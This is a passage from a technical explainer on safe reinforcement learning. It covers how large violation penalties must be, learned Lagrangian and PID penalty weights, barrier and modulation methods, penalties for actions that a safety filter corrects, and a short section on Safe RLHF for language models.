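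$$R_{\text{leave}} + \gamma \sup_{\text{outside}} V_p \;<\; R_{\text{stay}} + \gamma \inf_{\text{inside}} V$$

Here $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward on any step that leaves the kernel or starts outside it, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward on any step that stays inside. $V_p$ is the best achievable value in the penalised task, and $V$ is the best value a safe controller can achieve.

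A large enough penalty always satisfies this condition, provided that failure follows within a fixed number of steps after the agent leaves the kernel. Every path outside the kernel then leads to the penalty before discounting can make it negligible, so raising $p$ can make the values there arbitrarily low. The value of a safe controller does not change, because it never incurs the penalty. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite threshold $p^*$ therefore exists. In theory, for any penalty above it, every optimal policy of the penalised task is safe and also optimal for the constrained task.

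### How large the penalty must be

In discrete time, the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

- $T$ is the largest number of steps that failure can take once the agent is outside the kernel. The factor $1/\gamma^T$ makes up for the discounting of the penalty over those steps.
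- $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward available outside the kernel. The fraction next to it adds up the discounted rewards until failure, including the one at failure itself.
- $(R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}})/\gamma$ is the most that the agent can gain on the step that takes it out. Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for this step coming one step earlier.
- $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy. If staying safe is expensive, $V_{\min}$ is negative and raises the threshold.

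Suppose the agent earns 1 per step outside the kernel and nothing inside, and failure takes at most 10 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, it can collect 10.5 outside. The gain on the way out adds 1.0, and $V_{\min}$ is 0. Dividing the total of 11.5 by $0.99^{10}$ (about 0.90) gives a penalty threshold of 12.7. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent can collect only 2 outside, but the threshold rises to 4,095 because a penalty ten steps ahead counts for less than a thousandth of its size.

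| Discount factor | Reward of 1 outside, 0 inside | Cost of 1 on every step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12.7 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 22.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4,095 | 1 |

These penalties are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. In the example with rewards outside the kernel, the step that leaves the kernel earns nothing because it starts inside, while the formula allows for a gain of 1. At a discount factor of 0.99, any penalty above 11.6 would be enough there.

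The time to failure matters most when the discount factor is low. For a drone that hits the wall up to 50 steps after it can no longer brake in time, the threshold with the same rewards is 68 at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 2,150 at 0.9. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain. If the episode ended with a penalty on the first step outside the kernel, $T$ would be zero, and the threshold at a discount factor of 0.5 would fall from 4,095 to 3. Designers rarely know exactly where the kernel ends, but they can approximate it, for instance by penalising a drone for being on course to hit something.

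The required penalty also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues calculated it for a simplified satellite that can thrust towards or away from its planet and should hold a fixed distance, using a discount factor of 0.6. With a reward of 1 at the target state and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. A reward of 1 for being close to the right distance, at any speed, raised the required penalty to 111, because a satellite flying past too fast to avoid failure could also receive the reward. A reward that was instead lower for high speed and for thrust required a penalty of 136, because some safe states then had lower values than states from which failure was certain.

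The theorem assumes exact values, which a neural network does not provide. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in that case, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

### Agents that fail on purpose

The last column of the table describes a task in which every step costs 1, inside or outside the kernel, and only failure ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a safe agent incurs a total discounted cost of 100. An agent that fails avoids all costs from the next step on, which are worth 0.99 × 100 = 99 at the moment of failure. If the penalty is lower than 99, the best policy is to fail as soon as possible. The time to failure doesn't affect this threshold, because the penalty and the saved costs are discounted by the same amount.

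A longer horizon makes this problem worse, but it also gives a delayed penalty more weight. Both effects can occur in one task. Massiani and colleagues solve the case of a robot driving on a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 per second while falling off the near end. If the fall takes one second and the drive takes five, their formula gives a penalty threshold of about 59 for a time horizon of 0.2 seconds, 4.4 for one second and 5.4 for ten seconds.

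*ROSARL* has an even smaller example. An agent receives a penalty of 1 per step and can reach a safe goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one, and both end the episode. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the best policy always goes there, because its total penalty is 1 instead of 2. The agent chooses the goal only if the penalty for entering the unsafe state exceeds 2.

A designer can check for this problem by comparing the penalty for a violation with the total step penalties over a full episode. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) give an agent in a maze −10 for hitting an obstacle, which ends the episode. At each step, the agent also loses 0.01 plus 0.01 times its distance to the target. The maze is a square with sides of length 2, so the agent loses at most about 3.8 over the longest possible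 episode, 100 steps. It therefore can't reduce its total penalty by hitting an obstacle. The size of the collision penalty also affects learning, and they note that low penalties can lead to reckless movement while high ones can discourage exploration.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, avoid the problem by charging for failure at every later step. In their analysis, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives $-C$ per step in place of the task reward. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and failure takes at most $H$ steps, the optimal policy is safe when

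$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

If every step has a reward of $-1$, this becomes $C > 1$, so the per-step penalty after failure only has to exceed the per-step penalty for continuing. The program ends the episode and assigns the unsafe state a value of $-C/(1-\gamma)$ instead of simulating the endless stay there. With rewards between 0 and 1, ten steps to failure and a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ must exceed 0.106, which corresponds to a single penalty of 10.6.

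Thomas and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots. They first removed the constant bonus for staying upright that three of the tasks normally include, because it would have made part of the safety objective part of the task reward. Their agent practised on short sequences predicted by a learned model, so it could incur many penalties there instead of on the robot. It committed fewer violations than the same algorithm with $C$ set to zero. When they fixed $C$ by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but reward grew more slowly.

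Another remedy is to make every safe step pay. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, do this when they train a safety filter, which has no task of its own beyond preventing failure. The filter earns 1 for each step on which the system is safe and a learned model can predict it reliably. Otherwise, the episode ends with a reward of $-1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 100, the same size as the value of never failing. All values therefore lie between −100 and 100, and each value corresponds to a time to failure. If failure follows after $k$ safe steps, the value is

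$$\frac{1-2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

A value of 0 thus corresponds to about 69 steps.

Survival would be optimal here even without the penalty, because the filter would still rank a later failure above an earlier one. The penalty doubles the difference in value between immediate failure and permanent safety. Eisele and colleagues tested the complete system on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated walking robot, where it had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with. The filter, the learned model and the initial data all contributed to this result, and no experiment varied the penalty alone.

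### Why a fixed penalty cannot set a risk budget

The threshold theorem applies to constraints that the agent must never break. If the designer allows some risk, a fixed penalty generally cannot produce the desired amount. Massiani and colleagues show this with two actions. The safe action changes nothing and earns nothing, while the risky one earns a reward and leads to failure. The discount factor is 0.1. If the agent chooses the risky action with probability $\theta$, its return and its discounted risk are both $0.1\theta$. With an allowed risk of 0.01, the best choice is $\theta = 0.1$. In the penalised task, the agent maximises

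$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1p)$$

The best policy always takes the risky action if $p$ is below 10 and never takes it if $p$ is above 10. At exactly 10, every value of $\theta$ scores zero, so the training signal does not favor the correct policy over one that always fails.

The same happens on the ledge. Suppose the designer would accept a violation on one trip in ten. A fifth of ledge trips are violations, so taking the ledge on every second trip would use up this budget exactly. But the best policy always takes the ledge if the penalty is below 5 and never takes it if the penalty is above 5. This happens because a task without a separate constraint always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a risk budget may require the agent to mix actions in particular proportions. A task with many different choices can respond more gradually, because the best action switches at a different penalty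 for each choice, but the designer still cannot tell from the penalty how much risk will result.

SAC does mix its actions, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where the temperature, $\alpha$, is the weight on its bonus for randomness. No finite penalty reduces the share of ledge trips to zero. Reducing it to 1% takes a penalty of about 31 at a temperature of 1 and about 56 at a temperature of 2.

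In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) extend the earlier theorem to such policies. They prove that a large enough penalty makes the probability of every unsafe action as small as the designer wants. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action in each state of the kernel is safe. A designer can therefore train a random policy and deploy only its most probable actions. On a small grid with a cliff, however, a high enough temperature outweighed any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature.

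Randomness also had a benefit in their experiments. With a penalty of 90 for tilting a pendulum beyond 90 degrees, agents trained at higher temperatures kept it closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances, but they lost some reward because the task rewarded leaning towards 40 degrees. In a similar test with a one-legged hopping robot and a penalty of 500, high temperatures slowed the robot down, and some agents learned to stand still.

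### Penalties when chance plays a part

In a deterministic task, a very large penalty does no harm in theory because the best policy never incurs it, but this changes if every useful policy carries some risk. If the last step of the detour also breaks the constraint with probability 0.01, the detour is worth $8.1 - 0.0081P$. If the agent can also stay at the start for a value of zero, a penalty $P$ of more than 1,000 makes it stay there forever. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues likewise expect failure penalties to harm performance when no controller can rule out failure.

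*ROSARL* addresses random outcomes with a different definition of safety. A policy counts as safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that probability is not zero. The theory does not use discounting. It assumes that unsafe states end the episode, and it considers only policies that eventually reach some end state, which rules out waiting forever. The reward for entering an unsafe state must then lie below

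$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards. The diameter, $D$, is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and policies. The controllability, $C$, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as the outcome becomes a matter of luck.

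The product $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ is the most task reward that one policy can gain over another. Dividing by $C$ is necessary because a policy that lowers the probability of failure by 0.1 reduces the expected penalty by only 0.1 times the full penalty. In the two-step example, rewards range from −1 to 0, $D$ is 2 and $C$ is 1, which gives the penalty of 2 found above.

This "Minmax penalty" is the smallest that works for every task reward in the given range, but a particular task may need less. If the safe goal in the two-step example had a reward of 10, the formula would give a penalty of 22, even though the agent would choose the goal without any extra penalty.

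Calculating $D$ and $C$ requires knowledge of every policy, so the practical algorithm estimates the penalty from the critic. It tracks the lowest and highest values the critic has predicted and uses their difference as the penalty whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. This effectively assumes that $C$ is 1. In a noisy environment, repeated accidents lower the critic's estimates, which increases the penalty. The designer no longer has to choose the penalty, but it changes during training until the estimates stabilize.

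*ROSARL* first tests the idea on a small grid with lava, where a random action replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. With fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. More randomness increased the estimate. It also caused more failures, because the agent started next to the lava and could not always avoid it.

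A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. A collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. With this fixed penalty, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a relative of PPO, collided often. So did two algorithms with a separate safety constraint, even with a cost limit of zero. All three learned to collect reward quickly on short, risky runs. TRPO with the estimated penalty collided far less, but it also earned less reward. The two TRPO agents differed only in the reward they received for a collision, so comparing them is the most informative for the choice of penalty. The comparison shows that a penalty of 1 was too small for this task, even though a collision also ended the episode.

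### A robot that learns not to push too hard

Theory identifies which policy is best, but a penalty can also change how quickly the agent finds it. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) tested this on a robot arm that inserts a peg into a hole. The arm is rigid, so a small position error can produce a large force. They defined a collision as a contact force above a set limit, and ended the episode when one occurred.

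Their reward rose as the peg approached its target and as the contact force fell. It also included a small penalty per step, 200 for completing the task, and −10 for a safety violation. They trained SAC agents in simulation with eight versions of the controller, which differed in how many settings the agent could adjust. They then repeated the training without the −10 but kept everything else, including the reward for lower contact force and the rule that a collision ended the episode. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of adding a constant penalty to a reward that already discourages collisions.

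With the penalty, one of the best controllers reached a return of 100 after about 12,000 training steps. Without it, the same controller needed as many as 20,000. All eight versions also collided less during training:

| Controller | Collisions with penalty | Collisions without penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest learner with the penalty | 121 | 206 | 41% |
| Largest improvement | 183 | 392 | 53% |
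| Smallest improvement | 451 | 457 | 1% |

The counts are averages over three training sessions of 50,000 steps each. Without the penalty, some agents got stuck repeating episodes that ended early in a collision, probably because an agent that has never completed the task has not yet learned that a collision ends its chance of earning 200. The −10 penalty discourages collisions from the start.

Even the best of these agents collided more than a hundred times during training. On the real robot, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues used the penalty together with a mechanism that limited the effects of collisions. It blocked commands the arm could not reach or could reach only by moving too fast, and it ended an episode when the force exceeded its limit. The penalty taught the robot to collide less, but the two best controllers still averaged 34 and 45 collisions per session of 20,000 steps when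 fitting a metal ring onto a bolt with a clearance of 0.2 millimetres.

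## Penalty weights that change during training

A designer may know how much risk to accept, for example one unsafe trip in ten, but not which penalty weight would produce it. The Lagrangian method takes the accepted risk as input and adjusts the penalty weight during training until the agent's risk matches it.

### How the weight follows the limit

Let $J_R$ be a policy's expected return, $J_C$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit on that cost. The Lagrangian method turns the constrained Markov decision process into a problem with two unknowns:

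$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - w\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $w$ is the penalty weight, which the literature calls the Lagrange multiplier. While $w$ stays fixed, the term $wd$ is a constant, so the agent faces an ordinary task with the reward $r - w\,c$. The new part is a rule that changes the weight as training goes on:

$$w \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; w + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The weight rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it, and the learning rate $\eta$ determines how fast the weight changes. The weight cannot become negative, since a negative weight would reward violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the weight as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

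Suppose the designer allows a violation on one trip in ten in the ledge example, where a fifth of ledge trips break the constraint. The agent starts with a weight of 0 and always takes the ledge, so its violation rate is 0.2, which is 0.1 above the limit. With a learning rate of 1, the weight rises by 0.1 per update and reaches 5 after 50 updates. Above 5, the detour is better. Once the agent takes it, the violation rate is 0, and the weight falls by 0.1 per update until the ledge is better again. An agent that responds immediately keeps switching between the routes, and its average violation rate approaches 0.1. But whenever training stops, the final policy has a violation rate of either 0.2 or 0. A random policy like SAC's can meet the limit exactly, because at a weight of 5 both routes have the same value and it takes each of them half the time.

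### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) puts the changing weight directly into the reward. The critic learns from the penalized reward $r - w\,c$, and the actor is updated using the critic. The constraint itself may be an average over an episode or a probability of failure, which one-step backups of a discounted sum cannot represent. RCPO therefore trains the critic with a discounted sum of penalties as a proxy for the constraint, but updates the weight using the original constraint, measured over complete episodes.

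The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly and the penalty weight slowest, so that while each one updates, those slower than it stay almost constant. Tessler and colleagues prove that training with step sizes set this way converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint. The proof assumes that every policy at a local minimum of the discounted penalty satisfies the constraint, and it does not cover the policies that the agent uses before training converges.

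In the first experiment of "Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" (RCPO), a rover crosses a grid where shorter routes pass more rocks and 5% of moves go in a random direction. With failure limits of 1% and 50%, RCPO learned faster and more steadily than an algorithm that optimised the same objective using the returns of complete episodes.

A second experiment limits the average motor torque of six simulated robots to 25%. All agents trained with PPO for a million steps, and the fixed weights ranged from 0 to 100. Each cell below gives the final torque, followed by the reward.

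| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

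A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 left the swimmer and the humanoid above the limit, but it was so large for the half-cheetah that the robot earned no reward. The learned weight brought five robots close to the limit, although three of them ended slightly above it. It clearly failed on the walker, which stayed within the limit and earned more than five times as much reward without any penalty. An early rise in the weight may have pushed the walker into a poor policy from which it did not recover.

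ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reproduces only the half-cheetah experiment. It subtracts the weighted torque from the reward inside PPO's advantage estimate, and after a million steps its agent also walked forward within the torque limit. But the weights had a much weaker effect than in the original experiment. A fixed weight of 1 still allowed 39% torque, whereas 0.1 had stopped the original robot. The weight therefore needed a higher learning rate than the actor, which violates the proof's requirement that the weight learn more slowly than the actor. The post suggests PPO's limit on policy changes as a possible reason for the weaker effect, but the original robot experiments also used PPO.

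The printed code also differs from the formula. The update should subtract the torque limit from the measured torque, but the code subtracts a variable named after the weight. If that variable holds the weight, the update moves the weight towards the measured torque regardless of the limit. The reproduction would then show that a moderate penalty worked on this robot, but not that the weight had adapted to the constraint.

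### One critic or two

RCPO's single critic predicts the combined return, so every change in the weight changes what it has to predict. Suppose the weight on the ledge rises from 4 to 6 while the agent still takes the ledge. The value of taking the ledge from the start should fall from 8.28 to 7.92, just below the detour's 8.1, but it can fall only after the ledge state's own value does. If each sweep of backups closes a tenth of the gap at both states, the critic needs 17 sweeps to rank the detour first, as many as when the designer first added a penalty. If the weight keeps changing during those sweeps, the critic's estimates keep lagging behind it. The new weight affects PPO and A2C sooner, through the sampled costs in their advantage estimates, but their baseline still reflects the old weight.

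Separate critics for reward and cost avoid this delay, because the shaped value is the task value minus the weighted penalty value. The reward critic's estimate for the ledge is 9 and the cost critic's is 0.18, whatever the weight. The actor can combine them as $9 - 6 \times 0.18 = 7.92$ as soon as the weight reaches 6. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use two critics for this reason. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that separate critics avoid sudden changes in scale and only have to adjust as the agent's behavior changes.

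The code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* shows how PPO mixes the two signals at the actor's update:

$$\hat A = \frac{\hat A_r - w\,\hat A_c}{1 + w}$$

Unless the combined reward and cost signal is divided by one plus the penalty weight, a large weight also means a large step for the actor, which Stooke and colleagues found could destabilise learning. After the division, the weight determines only the balance between the two signals. At a weight of 9, for example, the cost makes up 90% of the mixture and the reward 10%.

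Algorithms that learn from stored samples, such as SAC and TD3, can also use the cost critic to adjust the penalty weight. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the weight rises or falls with the critic's average estimate over stored states. An error in the critic then distorts both the actor's updates and the weight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) keeps this error out of the weight by updating it from the actual cost of each training episode.

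### Old prices in the memory

A replay memory can hold old samples, and if the program stores the shaped reward $r - w\,c$, each sample keeps the weight used when the agent collected it. Suppose the weight rose steadily from 0 to 6 while the memory filled. A critic that samples evenly from the memory learns from an average weight of 3 and values the ledge at 8.46. The agent therefore stays on the ledge, even though the current weight should send it to the detour.

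When the penalty weight changes during training, stored rewards that include the penalty become outdated. An algorithm can avoid this by storing the reward and the cost separately and combining them with the current weight whenever the critic draws a sample. PPO and A2C have little need for this because they discard their samples after each round of updates. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024) take a riskier approach in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, which is built on SAC, shapes each reward using a weight and a cost critic's forecast, then stores the result. The weight and the forecast both change during training, so the replay buffer mixes rewards computed with different values of each.

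Old samples can also distort the penalty weight. The weight should respond to the cost of the current policy, but a large replay buffer mostly holds samples from earlier policies. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that weights updated very often from such samples overshot considerably and did not settle.

### Why cost and weight oscillate

Suppose the agent on the ledge responds 20 updates late because the critic and the actor need time to learn. The weight passes 5, but the agent stays on the ledge until the weight reaches 7. It then takes the detour until the weight falls to 3. The weight swings between 3 and 7 until training ends, and in each cycle of 80 updates the agent breaks the constraint at twice the permitted rate for 40 updates in a row.

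Stooke and colleagues found this pattern in most of the tasks they tried in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. The cost and the weight oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller. The usual update is an integral controller because the weight adds up all past differences between the cost and the limit. The weight keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, and by then the weight is too high.

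Their remedy comes from the PID controllers common in industry, which combine proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$w = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

- $\Delta$ is the current excess, $J_C - d$, so the proportional term reacts at once.
- $I$ is the running sum of past excesses, kept at zero or above. It plays the role of the old weight.
- $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. It raises the weight while the cost is still approaching the limit.

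The proportional term damped most of the oscillations on a four-legged robot. Raising the learning rate of the ordinary update also removed them. However, the penalty weight then jumped between extremes, and the robot received less reward.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that PID control depends too much on its three settings. Its method also estimates the disturbance that learning causes in the cost, and gradually lowers the limit from the agent's initial cost to $d$. It reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%. The Lagrangian is linear in the weight, so for a fixed policy the exact best response is zero if the cost is below the limit and the highest permitted weight if it is above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*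 (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective so that intermediate weights can be best.

Training becomes less stable with more penalty weights. *LOCU* (2026) applied PID control to several constraints at once and found that the costs followed their limits stably only in a narrow range of settings. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using a network to assign a different weight to each state makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network can generalise a high weight from a hazard to nearby safe states.

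The broadest comparison so far shows no consistent winner. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. For each task, they first tried 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs each. They then compared the best fixed weight with the ordinary update and with PID control at two cost limits. These are the average costs on the four navigation tasks:

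| Task | Ordinary, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Ordinary, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 9.6 | 4.1 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal | 9.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Button | 7.8 | 15.6 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Push | 8.9 | 10.7 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

At the tighter limit, the ordinary update met the constraint on all four tasks and PID control on one. At the looser limit, PID control met it on three tasks, while the ordinary update met it on one and exceeded it only slightly on the other three. The best fixed weight exceeded the limit in four of the eight cases, even after 250 training runs per task. PID control might have done better with other settings. Its results come from a single choice, with no derivative term and a proportional gain of 0.0001, whereas Stooke and colleagues mainly used 0.25 and 1.

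### Penalties that act before a violation

If the weight starts at zero, the ordinary update does nothing until the cost has exceeded the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (PCPO), use a barrier term that grows as the policy's expected cost approaches the limit. If $g = J_C - d$, the agent loses

$$-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) \quad \text{for } g \le -\tfrac{1}{\tau^2}$$

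and beyond that point the barrier continues as a straight line with slope $\tau$. The slope of the barrier acts as the penalty weight. With $\tau = 10$, it is 0.1 when the cost is 1 below the limit, 1 when it is 0.1 below, and 10 from 0.01 below onwards. The weight thus follows from the current cost and has no history that could make it lag. Unlike the barrier functions that encode task knowledge, this one depends on the cost of the whole policy and does not register how close a particular state is to danger.

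Yang and colleagues also add a small bonus for exploring near the limit. They tested PCPO on four walking robots with speed limits, using six runs per method. They set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. PCPO's average cost stayed within the limit on all four robots, while TRPO with a learned weight exceeded it on three, with large differences between runs. On the half-cheetah, where the limit was 450, PCPO earned a reward of 3,747 at a cost of 432, and TRPO earned 3,303 at a cost of 515. An older method with a plain logarithmic barrier also exceeded the limit on three robots, so acting early is not enough.

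Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, act on the reward instead. Their algorithm, Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO), adds the episode's cost so far to a cost critic's forecast for the rest. It multiplies each reward by a factor that depends on this total, $F$:

$$f = \frac{b^d}{b^d - 1}\,\big(1 - b^{F-d}\big)$$

With the paper's settings, $b = 3$ and $d = 25$, the factor is almost 1 at a total of 20, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. The actor's gradient also passes through the factor, so the actor learns directly how its later actions affect the forecast. During the first 50 rounds of training, the limit falls from 50 to 25 to leave room for exploration.

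On six Safety Gym tasks, with three runs each, SMPO kept the cost close to 25 and earned more reward than PPO with a learned weight. Removing the gradient through the factor slowed learning. However, the forecast discounts future costs, while the cost so far counts in full. With a discount factor of 0.99, violations several hundred steps ahead hardly count, although episodes last 1,000 steps. Multiplication can also turn negative rewards positive when the agent is over its limit. At a total of 27, a reward of −0.1 becomes +0.8, so the agent can gain by moving away from its goal.

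Honari and colleagues avoid this reversal by handling negative rewards separately and multiplying them by the forecast risk. But the usual penalty of 1 per step then falls to zero when the forecast risk is zero, so a safe agent loses its incentive to finish quickly.

A designer can also pay the agent for staying below the limit. At the 2025 IJCAI conference, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, presented a PPO variant whose actor has an additional loss term. If $x$ is the estimated excess of the cost over its limit, the term is

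$$\eta\,x \;\text{ for } x \ge 0, \qquad \eta\,\alpha\,\big(e^{x/\alpha} - 1\big) \;\text{ for } x < 0$$

where $\eta$ is now a fixed penalty weight. Below the limit the term is negative and works as a bonus of at most $\eta\alpha$, so the agent gains little by being far safer than necessary. The bonus leaves a safety margin. If one more unit of permitted cost always brings the same extra return, and $\eta$ is twice that return, the best policy stops $0.69\,\alpha$ below the limit.

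Hazra and colleagues compared this method with eight safe learning algorithms and plain PPO on three sets of simulated tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. The method had the lowest violations overall on two sets and came close to the best result on the third, Safety-Gymnasium. On that set they used a small bonus, with $\alpha = 0.1$, and the agents often exceeded the limit. On the half-cheetah and the humanoid, the same setting produced more reward but frequent violations, while $\alpha = 0.5$ kept the cost down. The designer no longer has to wait for a weight to adapt, but does have to choose $\alpha$ and $\eta$ for each kind of task.

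### Helpfulness and harm in language models

Training a language model from human feedback poses the same problem when a helpful answer may also be harmful. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The language model is trained to maximise the reward score while keeping the average cost score below a limit. The penalty weight $w$ rises when the recent average cost is above the limit, and the actor's update divides the combined objective by $1 + w$, as in robotics. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also take images as input. As with the drone's flights, a limit on the average still allows rare, serious failures.

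### Stating the limit instead of the price

RCPO still subtracts a penalty from the reward, so its agent learns from a shaped reward in the broad sense. However, the designer now states the constraint and lets training determine the penalty weight, instead of fixing the weight and finding out afterwards how many violations the agent commits. This makes the method constrained optimisation rather than reward shaping, even if the program still computes $r - w\,c$.

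If a designer multiplies all task rewards by ten, a fixed penalty must also grow tenfold to have the same effect, while a limit of one unsafe trip in ten can stay as it is. The change still affects training under a limit, because the penalty weight must grow more to reach the right value. Stooke and colleagues scaled the rewards of a navigation task up and down by a factor of ten, and the course of training differed greatly. It became nearly identical once they rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient.

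The designer also has to choose the weight's starting value and learning rate. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used software library, warns that high values can lead to low reward and low values to violations. Tightening the limit can also lower the return by an amount that is hard to foresee. On the Goal task, Spoor and colleagues found that lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the average return under the ordinary update from 22.8 to 6.6.

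## Penalties for actions that a safety filter corrects

An agent can learn from a violation penalty only by committing violations, whether the weight is fixed or changes during training. If a safety filter checks every action, the designer can penalise unsafe proposals instead. At each step, the policy proposes an action, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe one, the machine carries out the replacement, and the agent receives the reward

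$$\tilde r = r(s, a_{\text{exec}}) - w\,\lVert a_{\text{prop}} - a_{\text{exec}} \rVert^2$$

The penalty grows with the distance between the agent's proposed action and the nearest safe action, so it is zero for safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged. A penalty for constraint violations would have no effect here, because a working filter prevents violations.

In theory, any positive penalty weight is large enough. For every policy, there is another that directly proposes the actions the first would take after filtering. It visits the same states, earns the same task reward and never incurs the penalty. The best policies under the penalty therefore need no corrections, and they earn as much task reward as any filtered policy can. The penalty does not have to exceed the gain from breaking the constraint, because the filter already prevents that gain. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig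 make a similar argument in *Safety Filtering While Training*, but they warn that the weight affects what agents learn in practice.

### Which action to store

Suppose the safe limit is 1 and the policy proposes 3, so the machine carries out 1. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare four ways to learn from such a step:

| Stored action | Stored reward |
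|---|---|
| The proposal, 3 | Task reward |
| The proposal, 3 | Task reward minus a penalty |
| The executed action, 1 | Task reward |
| Both, as two samples | With the penalty for 3, without it for 1 |

In every case, the task reward and the next state are the ones that followed from carrying out 1.

PPO and A2C need the proposed action, because they adjust the probabilities of actions that the policy itself sampled. A policy that draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would almost never propose a 1. If the program stores a 1 from the filter instead of the proposal, an error in the critic's baseline moves the mean towards 1 when the baseline is too low and away from 1 when it is too high. With the policy's own samples, such errors cancel out on average because the proposals fall on both sides of the mean.

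Hamilton and colleagues saw PPO fail in this way in experiments that often used a fallback controller as the filter. With the filter off, PPO agents that had stored the executed action kept a pendulum within its limits for only 65 of 200 steps on average, while those that had stored the proposed action lasted all 200. The agents that stored the executed action also never docked in a spacecraft docking task.

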